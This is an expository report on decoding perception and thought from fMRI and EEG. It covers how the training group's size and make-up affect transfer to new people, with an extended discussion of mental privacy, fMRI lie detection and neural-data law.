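In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) then scanned two people with aphasia. One had mild to moderate difficulties, mainly with speaking. The other had severe difficulties with speaking and understanding, and impaired control of speech movements. Both watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the researchers used these scans to transfer decoders to them from three healthy people.

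The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories. Concepts were also laid out in the undamaged parts of the patients' cortex much as they were in the healthy volunteers. This is encouraging for a method that had previously worked only on healthy brains, but the alignment used up to four hours of scans from each patient, compared with the one hour that had been enough for healthy people.

The group's 2026 study, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, reports decoded text that could describe what participants were hearing about, seeing or imagining. During tasks without language, people with aphasia and healthy people processed similar amounts of information. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* found that concepts could be identified about equally well in the two groups while people thought of each concept's features.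 This evidence does not depend on the Texas group's decoder.

Helping someone to communicate is harder than decoding a film they are watching. Researchers can compare the decoded text with the film, but they have no transcript of what a patient wants to say. Small errors also matter more, because a decoder that recovers the topic but misses a "not" could turn a refusal of treatment into consent. A patient who understands speech or pictures could confirm or reject each suggestion, but this check may be unreliable for someone with severe comprehension difficulties.

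## Which people, and how many, should the training group contain?

The Texas group needed only two or three source people, because each new person first gave an hour or more of scans for alignment. If Ines gives nothing in advance, a decoder can learn only from the source people, so who they are and how many there are matter much more. A laboratory with a fixed budget also has to choose between scanning many people briefly and scanning a few at length. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which is better, largely because some tested their decoders on people in the training group and others tested them on new people.

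### From one source person to 167

Kong and colleagues measured how accuracy on new people changes with the size of the training group. They trained their film decoder on between one and 167 people, then tested it on ten people they had left out. For each of these ten, the decoder had to pick the right frame out of 100, so chance was 1%. The network had no parts specific to one person, so it could be trained on more people without getting larger.

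| Source people | New people: right frame ranked first | New people: right frame in top three | Source people: right frame ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 79% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 84% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% | 83% |
| 50 | 29% | 43% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 52% | 82% |
| 167 | 45% | 61% | 82% |

From 20 people upwards, accuracy on new people rose by roughly ten percentage points each time the training group doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Each additional person helped less than the one before, adding about half a point between 20 and 50 people and about a tenth of a point between 100 and 167. At ten points per doubling, the decoder would need to train on more than 2,000 people to do as well on new people as on those it trained on, and the trend may not continue that far.

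The rise does not depend on a particular network design. With 167 people in the training group, four designs scored between 34% and 45% on new people, and a better training method raised the best of them to 50%. Kong and colleagues also trained the networks for longer when the group was larger, but this is unlikely to explain the rise, because the network trained on one person already decoded that person's brain activity well.

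Everyone watched the same films, so adding people improved the decoder by adding more brains' responses to the same frames rather than new pictures. The number of people matters more here than the number of hours. A decoder trained on twenty film watchers, with about 17 hours of scans in total, was right 15% of the time. One trained on six people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, with about 200 hours in total, was right 1% of the time on new people. The second test was harder, with 300 candidates and unfamiliar photographs, but twelve times as much scanning did not make up for having so few people.

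Huo and colleagues also varied the size of the group from 10 people to about 200, drawing each smaller group at random five times. Reconstructions for new people improved most when the group grew from 10 to 25 source people, and the gains became small as it approached 150. Their network may have needed fewer source people because they had pre-trained it on resting scans from more than 40,000 others, from which it could already have learned much about how brains vary.

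### Held-out frames from familiar films

Kong and colleagues kept the 100 test frames out of training, but almost every one had a near-copy in the training data from a second earlier or later. The 45% therefore measures how well the decoder identifies a moment in a film after training on other people's brain responses to that moment, not how often it could identify something that none of the source people had seen.

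The 45% therefore measures how well the decoder recognises a moment in a film when it already has other people's brain responses to that film, but not how often it could identify something that none of those people had seen.

Random splits of this kind can raise scores. *LITcoder* (2025) compared ways of dividing fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Encoding models scored substantially higher when the test moments were scattered at random than when they formed continuous blocks, and removing the edges of the blocks lowered scores further. Leakage can also lead researchers to train a network for too long, because they use the error on validation data to decide when to stop. In *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2023), this error kept falling throughout training when brain signals had leaked into the validation data. With a clean split, it soon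 began to rise, which showed that the network was overfitting.

Two studies of the same films used stricter tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NEURONS++*, divided the films so that neighbouring clips were never split between the training and test sets. Their reconstructed clips matched the correct one of 50 categories 19.9% of the time, about ten times chance. However, they adapted the decoder to each of three people and tested it on those same people.

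In *SIM*, Dahan, Bénédict and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on 124 people and tested it on 25 others, using three-second film clips. The decoder could detect which clip a person was watching even when both the person and the film were new to it, so some transfer survives without near-copies of the test pictures in the training data. But software had aligned the scans by function as well as anatomy, so Ines would probably have to provide more than the scan being decoded.

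The near-copies cannot easily explain why accuracy rose from 2% to 45%, because they were there at every group size. But they limit what the rise means, as an experiment with EEG scalp recordings illustrates. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (Truong, Kokate and Delorme, 2026) trained a decoder on up to 1,863 people who had watched a short animated film. As the group grew, the decoder got better at telling which moment of the film a new person was watching. When new people watched a different film, its accuracy stayed at chance, however many people it had been trained on.

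The training film in that experiment lasted less than four minutes, while Dahan and colleagues had about an hour of scenes from many films. A training group therefore needs varied images as well as varied people. Scanning a thousand more viewers of the same short cartoon would do little to help a decoder with pictures that the cartoon does not contain.

### Men, women and similar brains

Kong and colleagues then asked whether the make-up of the training group matters. They trained decoders on different groups and tested them on one man and one woman who were in none of the groups. The table shows how often the decoder ranked the right frame first. For the similarity rows, they chose a separate group for each test person.

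| Training group | New man | New woman |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 36% | 25% |
| 50 women | 27% | 30% |
| 25 men and 25 women | 32% | 27% |
| 20 people most similar to the test person | 21% | 21% |
| 20 people, not selected for similarity | 17% | 18% |
| 20 people least similar to the test person | 8% | 2% |
| 20 most similar and 20 least similar | 21% | 20% |

Each test person was easier to decode when the training group was of the same sex, and scores with the mixed group fell in between. This is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes. Each percentage comes from 100 frames and one person, so a score near 30% could easily be nine points higher or lower by chance.

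These volunteers included same-sex twins, which may also have affected the result. If the test man's twin was among the 50 men, the decoder had trained on a brain unusually like his, an advantage that no group of women could have provided.

The effect of similarity is larger. To measure it, Kong and colleagues treated each scan as a long list of voxel values. For every film frame, they compared the test person's list x with each candidate's list y using cosine similarity,

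x·y / (||x|| ||y||),

which is 1 when the two patterns have the same shape, even if one is stronger. The ten candidates with the highest values for that frame each received one point. After adding up the points over all the frames, the researchers took the 20 people with the most points and the 20 with the fewest. Ranking people frame by frame keeps a few unusual frames from dominating the result.

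Most of the effect came from the bad matches. Decoders trained on the most similar people scored only three or four points higher than those trained on 20 unselected people, which could be luck, whereas decoders trained on the least similar people scored nine and 16 points lower. The least similar people may have had poor scans. Someone who moved a lot in the scanner would look unlike everybody, and their data would be of little use for decoding anyone. It would have helped to check whether the group least like the man also gave poor results for the woman, but the researchers tested each group only on the person they had chosen it for.

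A larger group helped more than a well-matched one. Fifty people of both sexes, chosen without regard to similarity, gave 32% and 27%, while the 20 best matches gave 21%. Kong and colleagues suggest that large groups work better because they are more likely to include people who resemble the new person. This can be only part of the explanation, because a random 50 of the roughly 165 candidates would include only about six of the 20 best matches, so the decoder must also have learned from many of the other 44. Adding the least similar people to the most similar, however, neither helped nor clearly hurt.

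Selecting people by their similarity to Ines may not be worthwhile, because it requires scans of her watching the same films they did. With those scans, the laboratory could align her brain with theirs or fine-tune the decoder on her, and either would probably add more than three or four points. Without scans of her, the laboratory can match her only on facts such as sex and age, and its best choice is probably a large, varied group.

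### Choosing source people from unlabelled EEG

Research on EEG suggests a way to choose source people without showing everyone the same film. In *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of people imagining left- or right-hand movements. A network pre-trained on about 2,500 hours of other EEG data turned each person's recordings into a set of points. The researchers then chose the source people whose points were closest to those of the person they wanted to decode. This required recordings from that person, but not labels showing which hand they were imagining moving.

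In one study, researchers built a training group for each of ten test people from the closest quarter of 42 candidates, usually 10 to 13 people. Decoders trained on these groups were right 77.3% of the time on average, compared with 69.6% to 75.2% for five random groups of 12 and 50% for guessing. Accuracy dropped to 72.6% when the groups included the closest half of the candidates.

Including poorly matched people therefore harmed decoding here, but not in Kong and colleagues' mixed groups. The decoding method may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained their network to make every source person's data resemble the target person's, and a poor match may distort the result.

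Their distance measure was also only a rough guide to which source people would help. When they trained decoders on one source person at a time, closer people tended to give better results, but the rank correlation averaged only about −0.3. In a separate comparison on the same ten people, choosing the source people added 2.4 points of accuracy, while aligning their data with the target person's had added about 7.5. Researchers would have to test whether selection helps as much with fMRI, which has far fewer large public datasets of people doing the same task.

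### Who gets less accurate answers

An unrepresentative training group can make a decoder less accurate for some people than for others. Kong and colleagues tested decoders on one man and one woman. The decoder trained on men was 11 points more accurate for the man than for the woman. Training on a balanced group of men and women narrowed the gap to five points and lowered the average accuracy for the two people by only one point. A test on two people cannot establish how large such gaps usually are.

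A single overall score can hide poor decoding for a minority of people. If a decoder is right 45% of the time for 90 out of 100 people and 8% of the time for the other ten, its average is still 41%. When the test group has the same make-up as the training group, it also contains few of the people the decoder reads badly, and researchers may not notice them unless they report a score for each person.

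The film data are unrepresentative. Dahan and colleagues used 174 of these volunteers, 106 women and 68 men, all healthy and with an average age of 29. A decoder trained on them has no examples from children, 70-year-olds or people who have had a stroke. Age and illness can change the blood response as well as the brain itself, so accuracy might be much lower for such people. The ten test people came from the same pool of young adults, so their 45% does not measure accuracy for these other groups.

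Evidence on language groups and patient groups is limited. The multilingual study of story decoding and the Texas group's work with aphasia patients both used the target person's own scans, so neither shows how well a decoder would work on someone from another group who had provided no scans.

Kong and colleagues' decoder always outputs a frame, so lower accuracy for people unlike the training group means more wrong answers, which look just like the right ones. A patient unlike the training group who relied on such a decoder to communicate would benefit less from it. Anyone who used it to find out what a person had seen would more often draw false conclusions about people from groups missing from the training data.

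### More people or more hours?

Banville and colleagues concluded that researchers should scan a few people many times. They analysed 498 hours of recordings from 84 people, made with EEG, fMRI and magnetic sensors. Each doubling of the recording time per person improved image decoding by about the same amount, and they found no plateau. Adding people hardly improved decoding and sometimes made it worse. Even in their largest group, recorded with EEG, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation between decoded and true image features by only 0.004, which could easily be chance.

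*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* reached the same conclusion for spoken stories. The decoder succeeded if it ranked the right passage in its top ten out of about 2,000, which would happen about 0.5% of the time by guessing. The decoder succeeded 27% of the time for the three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, and 6% for the other five, who had about four hours each. Because the two groups contain different people, the amount of training data may not explain the whole gap.

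The researchers then trained shared decoders on all 255 possible combinations of the eight people, with a separate first layer for each person. They reported the best combination for every group size, a choice that favours larger groups, yet pooling still barely improved accuracy. With a large network, it reduced accuracy for some people. Results were also nearly the same whether the source people had heard the same stories or different ones.

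Banville and colleagues saw no benefit from adding people, but Truong and colleagues argue that even Banville's largest group was too small to show one. In Truong's EEG experiment, training on up to about 50 people gave results little better than an untrained network's. Above that size, the decoder improved steadily. When trained on 1,863 people and tested on 108 others, it picked the right moment out of 101 about 8% of the time, eight times the chance rate.

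A threshold of 50 people may be right for EEG but should not be applied to fMRI, which is less noisy. Kong and colleagues' decoder already performed at 15 times chance when trained on 20 people, and Huo and colleagues found that adding people helped most when the group was smaller than 25. ZEBRA, Wang and colleagues' decoder that needs no data from a new person, improved even when the training group grew from four people to seven.

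Group size also cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Banville and colleagues and the speech study tested decoders on new recordings from people in the training group, while Truong and colleagues tested theirs on people outside it. The table sorts the results by who was tested.

| Study | Recording | Source people | Who was tested | Effect of adding people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banville and colleagues | EEG, magnetic, fMRI | Up to 48 | Source people | Little gain, or a loss |
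| *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* | fMRI | 1 to 8 | Source people | Little gain, or a loss |
| Kong and colleagues | fMRI | 1 to 167 | Source people | Almost none |
| Kong and colleagues | fMRI | 1 to 167 | New people | Large gain |
| Huo and colleagues | fMRI | 10 to about 200 | New people | Gain that levels off |
| Wang and colleagues (ZEBRA) | fMRI | 4 to 7 | New people | Gain |
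| Truong and colleagues | EEG | 10 to 1,863 | New people | Gain above about 50 |

Kong and colleagues' two rows are the most useful because they come from the same networks and the same scans. As the group grew, accuracy rose steeply on new people but barely changed on source people. If the researchers had tested only source people, they would have concluded that adding people barely helped, even with a group well above 50.

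In this comparison, near-copies of the test frames raised the scores for source people, which may have left little room for improvement. But pooling also made little difference on the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the test photographs had no near-copies. When Kong and colleagues trained on six people instead of one, accuracy for two of the six fell with data from the visual areas alone (from 86% to 83% and from 70% to 69%) and rose with data from the whole brain (from 46% to 49% and from 29% to 35%).

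A decoder for a source person can learn that person's patterns directly, so other people's data only fill in what that person's own scans leave uncertain. For a new person, all the training data come from the source people. New people are also harder to model than new images. *Rest2Visual* (2025) used resting scans to predict the brain's responses to images, and scored 0.38 for images absent from training but 0.14 for a new person.

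### Dividing 100 scanner hours

A laboratory that can pay for 100 hours of scanning could scan 100 people for one hour each, or two people for 50 hours each. The earlier toy model shows why the best choice depends on who the decoder is for. In that model, people's true weights vary around the population mean with variance T = 1, and an estimate from one hour of a person's scans has an error of S = 20.

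Let the laboratory scan N people for h hours each. If it averages their weights and uses the result on Ines, who is not one of them, the expected squared error is

T + T/N + S/(Nh).

The first term is the difference between Ines and the true population mean. The second arises because the N people may not be typical of the population, and the third comes from noise in their scans. Since Nh is always 100, the third term is 0.2 however the laboratory divides the hours. Only the second term changes, and it shrinks as N grows.

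For one of the participants, the laboratory can mix that person's own estimate with the group average. Writing V for S/h, the error of the best mixture is

TV/(T + V) + V²/(N(T + V)).

The first part is the error the mixture would have if the laboratory knew the population mean exactly. The second is the error added by estimating the mean from N people. With 20 people and five hours each, V is 4, and the two parts are 0.80 and 0.16.

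| How the 100 hours are divided | Error for a participant | Error for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1 hour each | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 20 people, 5 hours each | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 5 people, 20 hours each | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 2 people, 50 hours each | 0.34 | 1.70 |

A laboratory that wants to decode its own volunteers should scan a few of them for a long time, as Banville and colleagues advise. One that wants to decode strangers should scan many people, although reducing the training group from 100 people to 20 raises the error very little. Most of the increase comes when the group is reduced to only a handful.

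An EEG experiment fits this pattern. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) kept the total amount of training data fixed, varied how many people it came from, and tested the decoders on new people. The number of people usually made little difference. The clearest exception was a small training set of 360 short recordings of people moving or imagining movements, where five people with 72 recordings each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each.

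The toy model probably understates the value of a large group, because it uses only the average person. A real network can also learn how brains differ and adjust to each one, which may be why accuracy was still rising at 167 people in Kong and colleagues' study.

Their results give a rough idea of what 100 hours of real scanning could achieve. At 52 minutes each, about 115 people could watch the films, and the trend across group sizes suggests that a decoder trained on them would pick the right frame out of 100 from those films just under 40% of the time for new people. The same 100 hours would cover nearly three participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Decoders trained on single participants there picked the right photograph out of 300 for those same people 86% and 70% of the time, but training on even six participants was not enough to decode new people. At Banville and colleagues'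 estimate of $1,093 an hour for a 7-tesla scanner, the scanning would cost about $109,000 under either plan, though recruiting 115 people would take more work than recruiting three.

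## How does the choice of training data change the privacy risk to a person who is scanned?

If a laboratory uses 100 hours of scanning to train decoders on two volunteers, it gets decoders for those two people. If it divides the same hours among 115 people watching films, it can try the resulting decoder on anyone, including a person who never agreed to help build it. The risk to that person depends on what else the laboratory needs from them to decode their mental state, and how much of that they can withhold.

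### A scan, a fitting decoder and attention

To find out what Ines sees or thinks, someone needs a recording of her brain activity at the time and a decoder that fits her brain. She also has to have the content they want in mind, because a decoder cannot recover a story she isn't following or a memory she isn't recalling.

The choice of training data mainly affects how the laboratory gets a decoder that fits.

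| Whose scans trained the decoder | Main barrier | What Ines must knowingly supply | What a stored decoder or adapter allows later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many other people's | Getting a scan of her; low accuracy on fine detail | Nothing for training | Anyone with a copy can try it on any suitable scan of anyone, including old scans |
| Those of people who resemble her | The same, plus finding out whom she resembles | Her sex or age, or scans of her watching the source people's films | Use on her and on others like her |
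| Hers alone | Hours of labelled scans | From 25 minutes for five broad states to dozens of hours for photographs, with her attention throughout | Use on her later scans without more training |
| Other people's, then hers | About an hour of scans for images or stories | Attention to films, stories or pictures, though she may not know their purpose | Use of the shared decoder on her later scans, and perhaps of decoders that don't exist yet |

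Even training a decoder on an individual requires that person's help only once. Afterwards, the laboratory only has to scan her again while she is thinking about the relevant content. Nawa and Ando's yes-or-no classifiers, for instance, worked on scans from a different day than the training data. Deleting the decoder does little to protect her if the laboratory keeps the training scans, because it can train another.

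An adapter also contains information about Ines. In Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* (2026), Roman Beliy explains that the numbers his group's model learns for each voxel describe what that voxel responds to in images. If the adapter were stolen, Ines couldn't replace that information as she could a password, because she can't change how her visual cortex responds to faces.

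### The argument from cooperation

Scientists and journalists have often reassured the public that nobody can read a person's mind without permission. They argue that brains differ so much that a decoder must be trained on data from the person it will read. Collecting the data takes many hours, and the data are useless unless the person lies still and pays attention, which they say nobody can force an unwilling person to do.

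In Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, Lynn Le, a neuroscientist at Radboud University who was not involved in the research, says that everybody's brain is really different. Reconstructing the images that a reader of the article saw would therefore require a custom model and a lot of good data from that reader, who would have to concentrate on thousands of images in a loud, cramped scanner.

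The Texas story decoder seemed to support the same conclusion for language. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* reports that each decoder worked only for the person whose scans it was trained on.

This was a fair description of those decoders, but it didn't rule out better methods of transfer. Popular Science's *This AI-powered brain scanner can paraphrase your thoughts* quotes the Texas researchers' warning that "future developments might enable decoders to bypass these" requirements.

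The argument that Ines is protected because a decoder must be trained on her own data was only ever good for images and language. It was always weak for broad mental states, because population classifiers and emotion signatures need no training data from her.

### One hour, or none

Pre-training and alignment have since cut the scanning needed to decode images and stories to about one hour. Brain-IT, the image decoder from Beliy's group, produces reconstructions after one hour that are similar in quality to those of earlier methods after 40, according to the Hebrew article *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית* (בליזובסקי, 2026).

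Even an hour of scanning is useful only if Ines attends to the film. If she closes her eyes, the laboratory learns nothing about how her brain responds to it. But needing her cooperation for one hour protects her much less than needing it for 40. Someone who has to return for 40 sessions can change their mind before any of them, and the laboratory has to keep their goodwill for months. An hour takes only one appointment, and an employer could offer money for it, or the police could suggest that an innocent person would have no reason to refuse.

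Zero-shot decoders remove even this requirement, but they work less well the more detail someone wants. Refusing to help with training gives Ines hardly any protection against someone trying to learn a broad state, partial protection if they want the general subject of a picture, and quite good protection if they want the gist of a story.

Zero-shot decoding also affects people who were scanned years ago. If a university still has Ines's scans from an old memory experiment, it could run a new population decoder on them without contacting her. Most scans of this kind would reveal little, because they record responses to pictures and instructions that the researchers chose and already know. Resting scans are more sensitive because people's minds wander during them. Kragel and colleagues' emotion models already work on resting scans.

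### Silent films and informed consent

Alignment through silent films causes a different problem. Tang and Huth accept the part of the cooperation argument that says a new person must still cooperate while the laboratory records the alignment scans. But they point out that using films for the alignment and stories for the decoder can "obscure the relationship" between the data a person gives and what others can decode with that data.

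Suppose Ines joins a study of how the brain follows a plot and watches an hour of cartoons in the scanner. Two years later, another laboratory uses those scans to convert her brain activity into Jonas's voxels, and then decodes a story she hears during an unrelated experiment. She cooperated in every step that needed her and nobody lied to her, but she never agreed to have a language decoder used on her, and she could hardly have guessed that watching cartoons would make it possible. The cooperation argument assumes that people who have to take part can also decide whether to have their brain activity decoded, but Ines took part without knowing she had that decision to make.

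In principle, a laboratory can also combine a converter with any decoder that somebody later trains on Jonas's scans, such as one for emotions or memories, although the converter still works only for ideas that the films evoked. A consent form therefore can't list every future use of the converter.

Tang and Huth conclude that people need to know what brain data can be used for, and that mental privacy needs new rights and regulations. Ines's consent form could at least specify whether anyone may use her scans to fit any kind of decoder to her. This is easier to understand than a list of the films she will watch, and it covers the use that matters for her privacy.

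### What scientists said about Brain-IT

The question of consent returned to the news with an MIT Technology Review article about Brain-IT, published on 1 October 2026. *The computer that can read your mind* (Mark, 2026) reposted the article's opening, in which Michal Irani, who developed the tool with colleagues, hopes that it will reveal more about how the brain works. Irani also suggests that it might help fully paralysed people communicate, or let scientists re-create dreams. Judy Illes, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia who did not take part in the research, calls the work "magnificent" and is excited about its use for patients with neurological conditions.

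Other scientists were less comfortable. Corky (2026), in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, a post on a discussion site, quotes a passage from the same article about the danger that similar methods could reveal thoughts and mental images without consent. Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found the results very impressive but worried about what would happen if someone could "surreptitiously extract information about what you're thinking about".

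Sprague's worry depends on a condition that Brain-IT doesn't meet. Brain-IT reconstructs pictures that people were looking at in the scanner, and its one-hour version needs scans of the new person looking at known pictures. The results don't show that it can read free thoughts, intentions or dreams, as בליזובסקי notes.

Still, decoders are getting closer to reading private thoughts. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* (2025) describes a decoder by Tomoyasu Horikawa of NTT in Japan that writes captions for videos. Horikawa trained it on scans from six people who watched more than 2,000 videos, and it could also describe clips that they were only remembering. Horikawa and Alexander Huth both say that their decoders don't go too far, because they require consent and can't detect private thoughts. Huth adds that nobody has shown yet that a decoder can detect such thoughts.

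The experiment shows that a decoder of what people see can also work on what they remember, which removes one reason for thinking that private thoughts are safe. It doesn't show that a decoder can expose a private thought, because participants chose to recall the clips and the researchers knew which clips they could be recalling.

### The scanner and the chance to resist

The scanner is still a strong protection. It is so large and loud that Ines couldn't be scanned without noticing. She can also spoil the recording by moving. If she shifts her head by two millimetres, signal from one voxel turns up in its neighbour. Software can correct for some movement, but not for persistent, deliberate fidgeting. Clamping her head or sedating her would reduce the movement, but sedation would also change or stop the thoughts that the laboratory wanted to read.

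If she does lie still, she can direct her attention elsewhere. Tang and colleagues found that people could resist the decoding of a story by doing another mental task. In the experiment that Science News describes, the decoder failed to recover the story when people ignored it and thought about animals, did arithmetic or concentrated on a different story. As in the group's test with several speakers, a story that a person hears but ignores seems to leave too little trace of its meaning for the decoder to use.

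This protection applies to a decoder trained on anyone's scans, but the evidence for it is narrow. The volunteers knew what someone was trying to decode from their scans, and they only had to ignore a recording. It may be harder to hide pain, or fear of a picture one has already seen. If a classifier can recognise counting, an interrogator could also use it to detect that Ines is counting instead of answering, and might treat that as evidence against her. She also can't resist a decoder that someone runs on her scan after it was recorded.

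The low accuracy of population decoders also protects Ines's thoughts, but it doesn't stop anyone from believing a wrong answer. In a warning quoted by Popular Science, the Texas researchers likewise note that people could deliberately misinterpret inaccurate predictions for malicious purposes.

### The harm of a wrong answer

A person can lose a job or face a criminal charge because of a false reading, even though their thoughts stayed private. A particularly dangerous mistake that language decoders make is attributing an action to the wrong person. One person in the Texas study heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. Between 92% and 94% of the decoder's words were wrong, and Huth told reporters that it "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", according to Science News. If a witness were remembering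 an assault, such a decoder might produce a fluent sentence in which she was the attacker.

Classifiers can cause harm on a larger scale. Suppose an employer scans 1,000 people for a mental state that 50 of them are in. The classifier flags 80% of people in the state (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who aren't (its specificity). Several population classifiers have come close to this accuracy when choosing between two broad states. The employer would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so only 17% of the 230 people flagged would be in the state.

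With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of people in the state, the chance that a flagged person is in it is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

This chance depends heavily on how common the state is, as the table shows for the same classifier and 1,000 people.

| Share of people in the state | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
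| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

This classifier could help a doctor who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being in pain, but an employer who used it to screen the whole staff would mostly flag people who are not in pain. If only 5% of people are in pain, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be 95% for half of the positive results to be correct.

Population decoders are also most attractive for screening, because they need no training data from the people being screened. No employer would spend hours per person training separate decoders for 1,000 people, but running an existing decoder on each of them takes only a short scan.

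A second scan may not help much. If errors on the two scans were independent, flagging only people who failed both would leave 32 true alarms and 38 false ones, so 46% of alarms would be correct. But errors caused by differences between Ines's brain and the brains the decoder was trained on would probably repeat. If every error repeated, the share of correct alarms would stay at 17%. A decoder trained on Ines would avoid this source of error.

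A minority may also receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Suppose specificity is 85% for 900 staff who resemble the training group and 35% for the 100 who don't, which still averages 80%. If 5% of each group are in the state, the 100 people, a tenth of the staff, receive about 62 of the 190 false alarms, or almost a third.

### Lie detection

fMRI lie detection is the clearest real case of researchers finding a pattern in groups and a company selling it as a test for individuals. In the early studies, people's brains were on average more active in certain frontal areas when they lied. But an average difference may be absent in some people, and the same areas become active during other kinds of mental effort, such as answering a difficult question honestly.

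Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, tried to detect lies in individuals. Volunteers took either a ring or a watch from a room and then denied having taken either. The researchers developed a rule from 30 people and tested it on 31 others, and it identified the stolen object for 90% of them. But everyone in the study was lying about one of the two objects. The researchers only had to work out which denial was the lie, so the study could not show how often an honest person would be wrongly classed as lying.

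*Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009), a later study by the same group, included honest people. Some volunteers destroyed evidence in a staged crime and others didn't. Among those whose scans had first passed a version of the ring-and-watch test, the method flagged all nine who took part in the crime, but also ten of the 15 who didn't. At those rates, screening 1,000 people of whom 50 were guilty would flag all 50 and about 633 innocent people, so only 7% of the accusations would be correct. The groups were far too small to fix the rates precisely, but the result shows that the 90% figure was a poor guide to how the method would perform on innocent people.

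A federal court in Tennessee considered fMRI lie detection in 2010. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health care fraud, wanted to use fMRI tests by the company Cephos to support his claim of honesty. Cephos judged him truthful on one set of questions and deceptive on another. Its chief executive blamed the second result on tiredness and repeated that test, which Semrau then passed. Cephos could judge only the answers as a whole, not whether any particular one was true.

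The court excluded the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. The volunteers in the studies had lied on instruction about recent events, with little at stake. Semrau was 63, older than most of them, and faced prison over billing from years earlier. A rule learned from the volunteers might not fit him, and the company could not check this because it had no scans of him telling known lies about similar matters.

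People can also defeat the test. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to conceal a familiar date shown among unfamiliar ones. The test caught all of the liars when they did nothing to evade it, but only a third when they made tiny finger or toe movements at some of the unfamiliar dates. The test depended on the familiar date standing out, and the movements made other dates stand out too. Such movements could help someone keep a secret, but they also give a court reason to distrust a defendant who passes.

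Governments may return to the idea as decoders improve. *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology* (Klawans, October 2026) describes a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned of "significant risks" as neurotechnology moves from clinics into investigations, courts and prisons. In those places, cooperation is a poor test of consent. A prisoner who hopes for early release might lie still and pay attention because refusing would look bad.

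### What the law covers

Rules on neural data mostly regulate information about a person. These rules suit a decoder trained on one individual, because it is derived from that person's scans. They are less suited to a population decoder, which contains nothing about a new person before someone uses it on them.

The broadest rules are in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in Samarkand and which took effect on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025). It covers neural data and other data that people can use to infer mental states, so it applies to inferences as well as scans. It guides national policy but doesn't bind courts or companies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* lists practices that the Recommendation asks states to ban or restrict, including manipulative recommendations based on neural data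 and marketing to people while they sleep. These restrictions apply to what companies do with a decoder's output, regardless of which scans trained it.

Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* (2025) lists four US states with laws on neural data: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, California's law defines neural data to include signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while Connecticut's, due to take effect in July 2026, does not. This difference doesn't affect fMRI of the brain. Colorado's condition matters more, because its law applies only when somebody uses neural data to identify a person. The law might therefore not cover a laboratory that already knows who Ines is and wants to know what she is thinking.

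Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, makes the broader criticism that most of these states simply added neural data to the kinds of sensitive data in existing laws, although companies can learn a great deal about people's mental lives from other data. Solove argues that protecting the mind requires a different approach to all personal data. A rule about inferences would also suit brain decoders better than a rule about scans, because the harm to Ines usually comes from what somebody concludes about her, whether right or wrong.

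The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to fill the gaps. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. But it has to proceed case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

The main federal proposal on neural data, the MIND Act (U.S. Senate, *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, 2025), defines neural data as information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system with neurotechnology. Ines's scans clearly fit this definition. A decoder's conclusions about her and an adapter calculated from her scans arguably fit it too. A separate category covers signals such as heart rate, voice and eye movements when people can use them to infer mental states. A population decoder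 made from other people's scans would not be her data in either category.

The bill also addresses decoders by requiring the Federal Trade Commission to study the field and recommend standards for "computational models of the brain". The commission would have to consider separate consent for using someone's data to develop or deploy such models. If required, separate consent could help with the problem of silent films, because Ines would have to agree to the decoder as well as to the cartoons. The study would also cover law enforcement and uses that should be illegal even with consent. Banning those uses might protect the prisoner who can't freely refuse.

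The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, goes further in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (2026), arguing that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim. It says governments also need to oversee the models, devices, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse such data. The group accepts that many of the abilities it worries about are still unevenly developed. Its argument is strong for population decoders, because control over her own data gives Ines no say over a decoder that others built without it.

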